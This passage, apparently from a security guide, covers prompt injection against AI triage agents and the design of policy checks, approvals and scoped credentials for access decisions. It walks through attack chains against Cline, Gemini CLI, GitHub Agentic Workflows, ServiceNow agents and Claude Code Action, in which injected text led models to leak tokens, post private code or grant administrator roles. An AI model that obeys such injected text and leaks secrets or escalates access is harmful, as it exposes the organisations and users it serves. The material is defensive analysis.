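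The effect on users was mild. Rizwan reports that the release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without users' consent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. That may overstate the number of people affected, since automated systems also download packages. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of its editor extensions.

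The thief probably obtained the token through the triage job, but neither account establishes this. Khan calls the job the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the thief used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used it, without showing that one did. The evidence does prove that a stranger could run code in a copy of the job, and that someone misused a publishing token.

Giving a language model a shell in a job that reads strangers' text is, in Rizwan's words, "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline removed its AI triage workflows entirely, stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, and gave up long-lived npm tokens. Khan had suggested a smaller change to the triage job, limiting Claude to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. The attack would have failed at its first step in Datadog's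 sample, because the model there has no tool for running anything.

### How common such jobs were

In the same month that Cline added its workflow, the security company Aikido published Daelman's report *PromptPwnd*, which describes workflows that put outsiders' text into a prompt and give the model powerful tools or credentials. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, found at least five Fortune 500 companies affected. This suggests that the pattern was widespread, but Aikido doesn't say how many companies it examined, so we can't calculate a rate.

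Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line version of Gemini, had a triage job with this flaw. The model could only view, edit and comment on issues and print text, but the job also held a Gemini key, a cloud credential and a GitHub token. Aikido built a private copy with test credentials and submitted an issue that made the model write two of those credentials into the issue's description. On the real project, anyone could have read them there. Google fixed the job within four days of the report.

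A short list of tools is therefore not enough if one of them publishes text and the model can reach something secret. Daelman also tested Claude Code Action with the setting that lets anyone start it, and found that an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This held even when Claude fetched the outsider's text with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. Putting the title in a file, as Datadog's sample does, therefore probably protects less than the sample's limits on tools.

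Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action and more than 1,000 that use Google's equivalent. Many of these workflows may be safe. Of the four popular actions whose default tools Wiz compared, only GitHub's AI Inference gave the model no way to write files, run a shell or push code, so it comes closest to what sorting requires. Projects can still connect it to GitHub's other tools, and Daelman warns that an attacker could then use those tools through an injection.

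Secrets can also leak through a job's log. Some login tools leave a credential file on the machine, and Wiz found that models trained to protect well-known secrets may not recognise that such a file is secret. In one test, Gemini refused to post the file's contents in an issue but printed them in the workflow's log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the secret only after opening the file. By then, with detailed logging switched on, the log had already recorded the file's contents. Restricting which files the model can open prevents both leaks, whether or not the model recognises a secret.

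### Private text in a public comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project describe a job in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. It uses a separation much like the one in Datadog's sample. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a normal workflow runs in one trust domain by default, so a manipulated agent could reach the credentials there. In Agentic Workflows, the agent's job can only read. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent submits structured requests, such as one to add a comment, and separate jobs with their own permissions carry out those that the project allows. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an AI-powered check for prompt injection that runs before those jobs.

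In July 2026, Levi, who leads research at the security company Noma, showed in *GitLost* that such a workflow could still leak private code. When an automation assigned an issue, the workflow's agent read the issue's title and description and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma tested the workflow on its own repositories by opening a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

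GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma got past them by trying different wordings. It isn't clear which guardrail failed. The limits on write access did work as designed. GitHub promises that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify a repository, and this agent didn't modify one. It requested a comment, which the workflow allowed, and the comment's contents caused the harm.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. There may be no complete fix for the injection, but an organisation can prevent this leak by giving the agent a credential that reads only the public repository. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi attributes the danger to the combination of broad read access, input from anyone and a built-in way to publish.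 A workflow that lacks any one of these isn't exposed to this attack, so the finding doesn't mean that every project using the product leaks.

The help desk would create the same combination if it let the triage model consult personnel records to sort tickets better. The model could then put a salary in its comment, and the mail program would send the comment to everyone on the ticket. The desk could withhold the records, remove the comment field, or have a technician read each comment before it goes out. Withholding the records is the most dependable of these options because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing the salary.

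A cautious rule is to let the model read only what everyone who sees its output may already read. Replacing comments with labels from a fixed list slows leaks but doesn't remove the need for this rule, because a single label can reveal a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a colleague is on sick leave.

### Attacks that stay within the task

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured the effect of such restrictions in an application that writes hospital reports, some of which include a Covid-19 finding. In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data, and a user could alter the prompt on its way to the server. Kearns replaced that agent with several, each with only the data and tools its part of the work needed. The server assembled the prompts, a policy listed the tools each agent could call, and a detector screened incoming requests for injected instructions.

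The study consisted of 800 report generations and 500 attack trials on five small models, using invented patients. In data-field injection attacks, the attacker writes in a free-text field of the hospital record, much as a contractor writes in a ticket. These attacks succeeded in 42% of trials under the original design and 25% under the new one. The success rate of attacks through notes attached to retrieved X-rays fell from 31% to 10%. Report accuracy also rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler job.

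The results look quite different when the same trials are divided by what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Success, original design | Success, restricted design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 finding through a free-text field | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the Covid-19 finding through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
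| Make an agent use a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The restrictions stopped nearly all attacks that needed something outside the agents' task. Seven attacks had revealed a patient's record under the old design, and none did under the new one. In six of the seven tool attacks that the new design stopped, the model still tried to make the call and the policy blocked it, so the models hadn't become much better at recognising attacks.

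But the restrictions barely affected attacks that put a false finding in a free-text field. The agent that writes the report has to read that field and state a finding, so the restrictions could not remove either ability. A triage model likewise has to read the ticket and choose a category. Two attacks that resembled a physician's notes succeeded against all five models under both designs. The detector had let both through. It rejected only 2 of the 20 free-text attacks, and those were crude orders to disregard earlier instructions.

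The study has several weaknesses. Kearns wrote the attacks, ran each one once per model and design, scored the results alone, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes. The redesign made many changes at once, so most of the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Larger models might resist more of the false notes. Still, the difference between 73.3% and zero is probably too large for these problems to explain.

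Kearns suggests that the application write the diagnostic tool's result into the report after the model has finished, so that no text can alter it. This remedy, so far untested, is for facts that a dependable program already supplies. The help desk can do the same with the ticket author's name, account and department, which should come from its own records and never from the model's reading of the ticket.

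### Separating the reader from the planner

In Datadog's sample, a person wrote the steps in advance. An assistant that plans its own steps needs a different design, and several such designs divide the work between two models. In the dual-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers under names, so the privileged model can have the program send "summary 1" to a technician without seeing its contents.

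CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turns the plan into a program. Suppose a technician asks an assistant to find the open tickets about remote access, note which laptop each one mentions, and send each ticket's author the matching guide.

1. The privileged model writes a program for this from the technician's request alone, before any model reads a ticket.
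2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs the laptop's name, the quarantined model extracts it from the ticket.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares those records with a policy and refuses any call that the policy forbids.

A ticket can't add a password reset to this program, because the steps are already fixed. It can still mention the wrong laptop, and then the person who wrote it gets the wrong guide. Kearns reports that CaMeL solved most tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, with some loss of usefulness.

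FIDES, a design that Microsoft researchers published in the same year, labels each piece of data with how much to trust it and who may see it. Anything derived from the data inherits its labels, much as in Biba's scheme, and fixed rules use the labels to allow or refuse each tool call. The system can also keep untrusted text in a variable that the planner doesn't open, so handling the text doesn't lower the trust placed in everything the planner does next.

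In these designs, if the quarantined model returns a paragraph and the planner reads it, the paragraph can contain an injected instruction. Typed outputs prevent this because a date, a number or one of eight categories cannot contain an instruction. The value may still be false and may still affect which step comes next, so the program should offer only steps that the ticket's author is allowed to cause.

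Parts of this approach are already in use. GitHub Agentic Workflows keep write permissions away from the agent, although the agent that reads an issue also decides which actions to request. The popular actions that Wiz reviewed are less restrictive because they all insert directly into the prompt text that an attacker may have written. It is unclear how many organisations run CaMeL or FIDES.

Separating the planner from the quarantined model helps least when the untrusted text is the request. The planner has to read the contractor's ticket to know what the contractor wants, and the ticket's text can then steer it. For tickets, the desk has to write the possible plans in advance and let the triage model choose among them, which a fixed list of categories already does. The triage model then acts as the quarantined model, and a short script acts as the planner. A desk that only sorts tickets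 can probably get most of the benefit from that script, without installing a system like CaMeL.

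## Deciding access outside the model

A short script can turn the triage model's category into a next step, such as putting a ticket in the access-request queue. If the next step is granting a role, the help desk also needs a *policy check*, ordinary code that allows or refuses a specific action using rules and facts the model can't change. For example, if the model proposes granting an account the payroll reader role for 90 days, the policy check examines the role, account and duration, and the provisioning program grants the role only if the check allows it.

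An instruction in the model's prompt can't replace an access check outside the model. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe a refund agent. They treat an instruction never to refund more than the order total as only a soft constraint, and enforce the limit in separate code. But one rule in their demonstration only tests whether the permitted amount appears somewhere in the text of a database update, which doesn't establish that the refund equals that amount. A policy check should compare the actual amount, role or account with a trusted record.

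### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Mellafe Zuvic separates two controls that developers often confuse. *Capability gating* determines which tools a model can call. *Per-call authorisation* determines whether a particular call may go ahead, given its arguments and the person it is for. If the desk gives its triage model a tool for granting roles, neither capability gating nor a check that the call is well formed determines who may receive which role.

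Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit (which connects agents to Stripe's payment service) to see whether these popular toolkits for building agents make the second decision by default. To make it, a toolkit must compare the values in a model's request with a policy before the tool runs, and refuse the request if the comparison fails. All of the toolkits limited which tools a model could call, but none checked the values by default.

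LangChain and LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check the form of its arguments, and run it. Developers can add code that observes each call or a step for human approval, but neither toolkit requires either. LlamaIndex works much the same way. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model and doesn't record a security event, so attempts to probe for tools may go unnoticed.

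Stripe's toolkit lets a developer list the permitted kinds of action and restrict the agent's key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies. A key that permits refunds therefore doesn't distinguish legitimate refunds from illegitimate ones. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, which may check more, but Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine it.

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed model output containing a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code made the change in a simulated payment system, and a similar test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. A policy check placed in front of the tool blocked the same request.

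Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of toolkits. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three confined a hijacked agent by default. They also found that the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, provide partial protection. An MCP access token is short-lived and works on only one server, but the standard doesn't narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another.

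Dantuluri and Sundi's employer sells a product for this gap, and Mellafe Zuvic built a tool to fill it, so they had some incentive to find a gap. Still, anyone can check the public code. Neither paper claims to have found a vulnerability in the usual sense, since these toolkits aren't presented as authorisation systems. A team that uses one has to add its own authorisation check.

### ScopeGate's five stages

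ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's policy check, sits between the model and the tools and uses no language model. Its five stages were designed mainly for payments, but the help desk can adapt them to role grants.

| Stage | Rule for a payment | Rule for a role grant | A request it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists this tool | Tickets may lead to this kind of action | Creating a new role |
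| Authorisation | The destination account is on an approved list | The system's owner has approved this role for this account | Payroll reader for the contractor, without the owner's approval |
| Ceiling | The amount is a finite number between zero and the limit | The role is one that tickets may lead to, and the duration is within that role's maximum | Payroll reader for 365 days when the maximum is 90, or any grant of full administrator rights |
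| Idempotency | Trusted code has supplied a key identifying this payment | The request refers to an approval that nobody has used yet | A second grant based on one approval |
| Default deny | Everything above has passed without an error | The same | Any grant while the personnel system isn't responding |

*Idempotency* means that repeating a request has no further effect. ScopeGate's published algorithm only confirms that a key is present, so the desk would have to add code that looks up the approval and marks it as used.

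The authorisation stage needs a larger change, because ScopeGate checks each argument against a separate list of permitted values. If the desk listed every current account and all 20 roles, the contractor's account would be on one list and "payroll reader" on the other, so the grant would pass. The desk has to check that a single approval contains the same role, account and end date.

The ceiling stage shows how an ordinary programming error can defeat a policy check. An early ScopeGate prototype rejected an amount only if it was greater than the limit. It let through a value meaning "not a number", because a greater-than comparison with that value is always false. Mellafe Zuvic found the error in testing and changed the rule to require a finite number within the permitted range. A desk that checks only whether a duration exceeds 90 days could make the same mistake with an empty end date,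 which many systems treat as permanent access.

In the main tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared unauthorised requests, which included disguised account names, values of the wrong type and invalid amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack it for 40 rounds and gave the model ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorised requests. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless requests that it allowed. In a separate test, it refused none of ten legitimate requests.

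These results are encouraging, but one person designed the control, wrote the tests and reported the outcome. The numbers are also small. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate requests, which is consistent with a refusal rate of up to about 26%, by the same calculation that sets limits on steering rates. The number of failed attacks matters less because a reviewer can read the published algorithm, which is only about 20 lines long. Neither testing nor reading the code can establish that an organisation's list of approved accounts is correct.

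### Keeping model output out of the policy

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. Otherwise an attacker who steers the model's request could also steer the rule meant to check it. Suppose the triage model fills in a "department" field on each ticket, and the policy check reads that field to see whether the requester works in finance. The check would then authorise the contractor's access based on the contractor's false claim about moving to finance.

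The connection between a model's output and an access decision can be longer and harder to see. The desk might have a model summarise closed tickets, and a nightly script might use those summaries to update the directory of system owners. A contractor could then use tickets to influence who is listed as the payroll owner, weeks before asking for payroll access. To find such paths, the administrator can trace each fact the check uses back to its sources and list the people and programs that can change it, including programs that act on model output.

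Mellafe Zuvic's rule also covers policies that a model wrote in advance, so taken literally, it would bar an administrator from using a policy drafted by a language model, even after reviewing it. That seems too strict if the model has read no tickets and the administrator checks every line, because the administrator is then endorsing the policy. But if the model generates several hundred lines and nobody reads them, the model is in effect deciding who gets access.

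### Facts the check can use

The check on the payroll request depends on who is asking, what the company's records show about them, what conditions the role has, and whether the payroll owner has approved this grant.

The requester's identity should come from the login session, never from the text of the ticket. Meta's AI support assistant shows what can happen without a reliable identity check. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that intruders briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official in May 2026, after instructions for tricking the assistant had circulated online. The assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of a password reset. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), it apparently could change addresses and reset passwords without enough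 safeguards to confirm who was asking.

A policy check could have required confirmation through an existing contact on the account before adding a new one. The confirmation has to be hard to fake. Malwarebytes reports that attackers succeeded even when Meta's enhanced security required further verification, apparently by making deepfake videos from their targets' Instagram pictures.

A login can also be valid when the link between the person and the account is weak. ServiceNow sells software that many companies use for their help desks. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* explains that many outside services connected to it with one fixed secret for the whole service, which didn't identify individual users. A feature called auto-linking could then match an outside identity to a ServiceNow account, and all later actions ran with that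 account's permissions. A policy check that relies on "the authenticated requester" therefore depends on how the system made that match.

The payroll role's entry conditions might be that the person currently belongs to the finance department and has completed privacy training. If the contractor's personnel record still lists them under network support, the check can refuse the request, or hold it until the personnel department confirms the move, without evaluating the explanation in the ticket. The system should automatically grant the role to people who meet the conditions only if the payroll owner has decided in advance that everyone who meets them may have it.

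### Approvals that a model can't produce

An approval is useful only if neither the triage model nor anyone writing to it can create one. A comment containing "approved" doesn't qualify if the model can post comments, and neither does a label the model can add. In the Google case, even a collaborator's account wasn't enough, because a model was posting through it.

At the desk, the payroll owner could confirm the exact grant on a separate approval page, which would take its details from the request that the provisioning program will carry out. The page would save the approval under a unique number in a database that the triage model's account can't change.

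In Saboo and Dong's refund example, the agent signs every change with its own key, so an auditor can establish which agent made a change and detect later tampering. The signature doesn't necessarily show that anyone approved the change, because an agent tricked into paying $10,000 would sign that payment too. Saboo and Dong rely on the separate gateway to enforce the refund limit. If the desk wants a signature to count as approval, only the payroll owner should be able to make it.

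The approval also has to refer to exactly one action. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* analyses the August flaw that let a collaborator move the cutoff for comments by reapplying a maintainer's label. The software looked for the approval by event type and label name, which several events can share. Also checking who added the label would not fully fix this, because a maintainer can apply the same label twice. Sood recommends carrying the original event's identifier through the whole job and refusing to continue if several events could match.

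The desk can have the provisioning program look up a specific approval, such as number 4,817, instead of the latest one on the ticket. If anyone changes the role, account or end date after the owner approves, the request no longer matches the approval and the owner has to decide again.

### The requester's rights or a service account

The desk also has to choose which account carries out each action. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* describes a common choice, which is to have an agent use its own *service account*, one that belongs to software instead of a person. It warns that this can be a poor fit for an assistant that works closely with a user, because it acts on the user's behalf. If the service account can read every ticket, the assistant might show a contractor a ticket that the contractor couldn't open directly. If the assistant uses the contractor's rights instead, the ticketing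 system applies the contractor's usual limits.

It isn't always clear whose rights an agent should run with. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who starts them, and the security company AppOmni found that an attacker could exploit this. AppOmni created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's, and had that user submit a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent invoked a more powerful agent, which read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give an attacker the administrator role.

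ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The access controls correctly applied the administrator's rights, but the low-privileged user had written the instructions. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni, which also sells monitoring for such agents, recommends keeping powerful agents in separate teams and having a person approve actions that change records or send email.

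The following table compares the options for the invented desk, assuming that an attacker controls the model's output.

| Rights used for the action | Contractor asks for payroll reader | Contractor's ticket tells the model to open a colleague's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's | Refused, even with the payroll owner's approval | Refused |
| Those of the technician who starts the run | Granted if the technician can assign the role | Opened if the technician can read it |
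| A broad service account | Granted | Opened |
| A service account with a policy check on each action | Granted only with the owner's approval | Refused, because the contractor may not read it |

Lookups are safest when they run with the contractor's own rights. Those rights can't be enough to grant a role, because people request access they don't already have. The desk therefore needs a service account for grants, and should limit it to the roles that may be granted through tickets. Then, even if the policy check fails, the attacker can't use that account to obtain full administrator rights.

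Google Cloud now offers each agent a separate identity, and its audit log records both the agent and the user who delegated the task. This makes it easier to reconstruct what happened. But in the ServiceNow example, a log of the agent and the administrator would omit the ticket's author, who caused the problem, so the desk should record the author too.

### The flaw in Claude Code Action

Claude Code Action normally starts only for people with write access to a project. RyotaK (2026) showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* that bots were exempt from this rule. If an account's name marked it as a GitHub App, an account type for software, the jobs it triggered started without a check of its permissions.

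This was unreasonable because a project's administrators are not the only people who can introduce such bots. Anyone can register a GitHub App, and the app can open an issue in any public project, even if nobody there has installed it. One of the action's two modes also checked that a person had triggered the job. The other, agent mode, did not, so a stranger's bot could supply text to a job that was supposed to accept only trusted input.

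Anthropic's issue-triage job ran in agent mode. It could read and update issues, and it held credentials that proved its identity to Anthropic's server. An attacker could write an issue that made Claude copy those credentials into the issue, where the attacker could read them. The attacker could then exchange them for a token that allowed changes to the project's code, issues and workflows. The repository containing Claude Code Action had a similar job, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

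RyotaK also found a way to get the same result without a bot, by moving from a triage job with few permissions to a job with many. Each part depended on the next part trusting it.

1. Anthropic's example triage job let anyone start it. Its token could edit issues but couldn't change code.
2. A stranger's issue could make Claude include that token in the job's summary, which anyone could read.
3. When a maintainer opened an issue that mentioned Claude, a second job started, with access to credentials for changing code.
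4. The stranger could use the first job's token to edit the maintainer's issue before Claude read it. The second job had already confirmed that a maintainer triggered it, so it would treat the new text as the maintainer's.

Anthropic's documentation had warned that letting anyone start a job was risky. It advised doing so only for jobs with extremely limited permissions, such as a labelling job that could only write to issues. But permission to write to issues includes permission to edit other people's issues. Similarly, a help desk triage account that can edit any ticket could change a manager's submitted request before the payroll owner sees it. The account should only be able to set labels on the current ticket.

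Anthropic fixed the bot exception four days after RyotaK reported it on 12 January 2026. By default, GitHub Apps can no longer start agent-mode jobs. Further repairs followed through April. Claude Code Action now ignores issues and comments edited after the job is triggered, keeps the summary off by default, and withholds credentials from programs that Claude starts. Anthropic also added a small policy check around GitHub's command-line tool. When Claude uses the tool to view an issue, the check accepts only a plain issue number, because other values could send data elsewhere.

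The Hacker News found no public evidence that anyone had attacked a live target through Anthropic's own repository, and RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories. But attackers had exploited variants of the misconfiguration, including the one at Cline. The fix for edited issues also depends on an accurate cutoff time, which the August flaw undermined.

Even a perfect check on who triggered a job wouldn't establish who wrote everything the job reads. A maintainer can call Claude in a discussion that already contains a stranger's comment, so the project still needs a policy check when Claude tries to change something. An attacker who steals the job's token can use it from another machine and avoid any check inside the job. The policy check would therefore have to run on the server that accepts the change, or the token would have to have narrow permissions.

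### Capability-based designs

Several designs from 2026 issue narrow, temporary permissions, much like the capabilities that Hardy preferred for the Tymshare compiler. One of these, *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), separates the program that decides on a tool call from the gateway that carries it out. The agent requests a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine then checks the request, the source of its sensitive arguments, and the permissions the agent already holds in that session. If the checks pass, the engine issues a signed token for that action, which the gateway verifies before running the tool. In the paper's banking example, the token lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer.

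The model supplies the declared purpose, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good intentions. The declared purpose only prevents a token issued for one purpose from being used for another. The checks on arguments are more informative because they require a payment recipient to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instruction, and not solely in a document the agent has read.

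This is more flexible than ScopeGate's fixed list of accounts, but it needs adjusting for a help desk. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests, the user is honest and the documents may be hostile. At the desk, the user's instruction is the ticket, so a contractor who writes "payroll reader" in it would be writing the text that the system trusts. The desk should treat the ticket as untrusted and accept the role only from the owner's approval.

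On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. These figures come from a single run for each condition, using policies that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote themselves. Some of the remaining attacks got through because a policy didn't restrict an argument or mark a source as untrusted. Others aimed only to change what the model wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

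They also compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system for which the same model wrote the policies during the run. With GPT-4o, agents completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap, because Progent's policies often blocked values that the model hadn't anticipated. For a help desk, letting the model write the policy would also break Mellafe Zuvic's rule.

AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refused request and, by default, suspends the agent after three consecutive refusals or other anomalies. If a desk runs a single triage agent, a contractor could perhaps stop all triage by submitting three tickets that provoke forbidden requests. The desk could avoid this by keeping a separate score for each ticket author, or by sending repeated refusals to a technician without suspending the agent.

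Dantuluri and Sundi study agents that pass work to other agents. In their design, each transfer can only narrow the permissions, and a token expires, can be revoked, and works only for the program that received it. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised agent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad credential. The size of that difference depends on the environment they built, but it illustrates how the design ties the possible damage to the agent's task, however many systems the company adds.

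As they expected, their protection failed in one test, when an attacker could impersonate the program that held the token. RyotaK's attacker would have been in a similar position after stealing the credentials that proved the job's identity. Under a narrow design, though, impersonating a triage job would have given the attacker only the permissions needed for triage, not write access to the code.

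A desk with one provisioning program can probably get most of this benefit from a policy check directly in front of that program. Separate tokens become more useful when several agents hand work to each other or act on systems in different departments.

### Missing records, old permissions and refused requests

A policy check depends on records that are often incomplete, for instance when a technician has pasted a contractor's message into a new ticket. This matters less for a payroll grant, because the check requires the payroll owner's approval and doesn't rely on the ticket's text. It matters more for actions that the check allows based on the author's own rights, such as opening a restricted ticket. When the desk can't establish who wrote something, it should assume the author was the least privileged person who could have written it.

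Permissions can also be out of date. If the personnel system sends its changes to the desk once a night, a contractor whose contract ends in the morning could still pass the check that afternoon. ScopeGate keeps its policy fixed during a conversation, which prevents anyone from altering it but could also keep outdated facts in use. The desk can keep the rules fixed and still read the facts from their original source just before each grant. It also has to remove access when somebody later changes jobs, because the check at the time of the grant can't detect that change. An end date on every grant limits how long people keep access they should have lost.

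Another gap is that individually acceptable grants can add up to access nobody would have approved. For example, one role might let a contractor add a supplier, and another might let them pay suppliers. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulated permissions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. AgentCap can forbid combinations within one session, but a contractor can request the second role in a new ticket next week, so the desk's check should cover all the roles the account already holds.

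Somebody has to maintain these rules. With 20 roles, the desk must define an owner, entry conditions and a maximum duration for each one, and consider 190 possible pairs of roles. Even small policies can contain errors. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, and their analysis tool found that nobody could use the permission to delete a customer because its requirements conflicted with another rule. The desk can catch such mistakes by submitting one legitimate test request for every role after each policy change.

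Some legitimate requests will still fail. A new finance employee may ask for access before the personnel department has recorded the move, or the payroll owner may be on holiday. The desk should tell the requester which record or approval is missing and send the case to someone who can correct it. Each owner also needs a named deputy. Otherwise, technicians will probably start granting urgent requests by hand under an administrator's account, which bypasses the policy check.

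## When a classifier's score may enter an access decision

The help desk's policy check relies on recorded facts, such as a department or an approval. Many companies also use a score from a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories or estimates how likely each category is. This is reasonable because an attacker with a stolen password passes every check on department and role, since those records describe the real employee. An unusual location or hour may be the only sign that something is wrong.

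### Scores in current access systems

*Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the practice. Under *zero trust*, being inside the company's network doesn't make a user or device trusted. A policy engine decides each request using a *trust algorithm*, which takes as inputs the request, records about the user, the state of the device, the requirements of the resource and reports of current threats.

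A criteria-based trust algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition. A score-based one calculates a confidence level from weighted inputs and grants access if that level exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it refuses or limits access, for example by allowing a file to be read but not changed.

A triage label can make up for a missing requirement in a score-based algorithm, but not in a criteria-based one. Suppose the desk gives 40 points for a valid login, 30 for a finance department record, 15 for a well-maintained laptop and 15 if the triage model labels the ticket's explanation plausible. It grants a role above 65 points. The contractor who falsely claims to have moved to finance has 55 points from the login and laptop, and a plausible story raises the total to 70, enough to get the role without a finance record. In a criteria-based algorithm, plausibility would be one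 more condition, and the contractor would still fail the condition about finance.

NIST's inputs to an access decision come mainly from company records and monitoring, and it doesn't suggest scoring the requester's story. It treats the user's existing privileges as the starting point and recommends considering recent behaviour where possible. If a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day opens more than 100, the system may send an alert. If an accountant signs in at midnight from an unrecognised location, it may require stronger proof of identity. The example systems in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, developed with 24 collaborators, show that zero trust can be put into practice.

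Microsoft Entra, a service for managing accounts and sign-ins, includes a score of this kind. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* explains how it works.

1. During each sign-in, Entra ID Protection analyses hundreds of signals and estimates the probability that the account's owner did not authorise the attempt.
2. It sends the resulting risk level to another component, Conditional Access.
3. Conditional Access applies the customer's policies, which can block the sign-in, allow it, ask for a second login factor such as a code from a phone, or make the user sign in again.

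A separate score estimates whether someone has compromised the account, for instance because its password has leaked. A high score can force a password change. Microsoft describes these risk-based policies as an extra layer that works with a customer's existing access policies. But customers can't fully inspect how the score is calculated. Microsoft gives no specific details, according to D'Haese (2021) in *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, a detection rule for the security company Elastic.

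### How far to trust the information behind a score

In *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, another NIST publication, Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) discuss *attributes*, the named values that access decisions depend on, such as "department: finance". They give self-reported attributes the lowest level of confidence, those from authenticated sources a medium level, and those from the original source a high level. They also warn that people should not be able to alter their own clearance. If someone has the wrong attribute, they get the wrong access, whether the cause was error, delay or malice.

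Trusting where a value came from is different from trusting that it is true. A lender may be sure that a credit score came from a particular agency and still disagree with the number. Similarly, the provisioning program can verify that a label came from the desk's triage model, but the label may still be wrong because it depends on the contractor's unsupported claim about finance.

The signals behind a sign-in score are usually harder to fake, because the company's systems observe much of the user's behaviour directly. But a careful attacker will try to look normal and may be able to imitate an employee's usual location and hours, so a low-risk score is weaker evidence than a high-risk one.

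### The restrict-only rule

Under the *restrict-only rule*, a label may reduce access or call for more checks, but may never grant access or lift a restriction. A classifier's score counts as a label here. Let *D* be the set of actions the system would allow with the classifier switched off, and *A*(*s*) the set it allows when the classifier returns the value *s*. The rule requires

*A*(*s*) ⊆ *D* for every possible *s*.

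An attacker who can choose *s* still can't get more access than *D*, however high the steering rate is. The desk can test this with the stub from its earlier tests. The tester submits the same request once with the classifier switched off and once for each value the stub can return, then compares the resulting access. Any action allowed only when the stub is running breaks the rule.

The test doesn't establish whether *D* is acceptable. Microsoft gives the example of requiring a second factor when sign-in risk is medium or high, which produces the same behaviour as skipping the second factor when risk is low. The score adds a check if the company is content with passwords alone, but waives one if the company believes every sign-in needs a second factor. To judge *D*, a company can imagine that the classifier gives everyone its most reassuring answer for a month, and ask whether it would accept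 the result.

| How the desk uses the output | What happens if the answer is always reassuring | Does it follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| High risk adds a second factor where a password is normally enough | People sign in with a password, as the company already accepts | Yes |
| Low risk skips a second factor that the company requires | A stolen password is enough to get in | No |
| "Unusual request" adds a second approver for a payroll role | The payroll owner still has to approve | Yes |
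| The desk approves any role request that isn't flagged | Anyone who asks gets the role | No |
| "False alarm" unlocks a suspended account | An attacker can undo the suspension | No |

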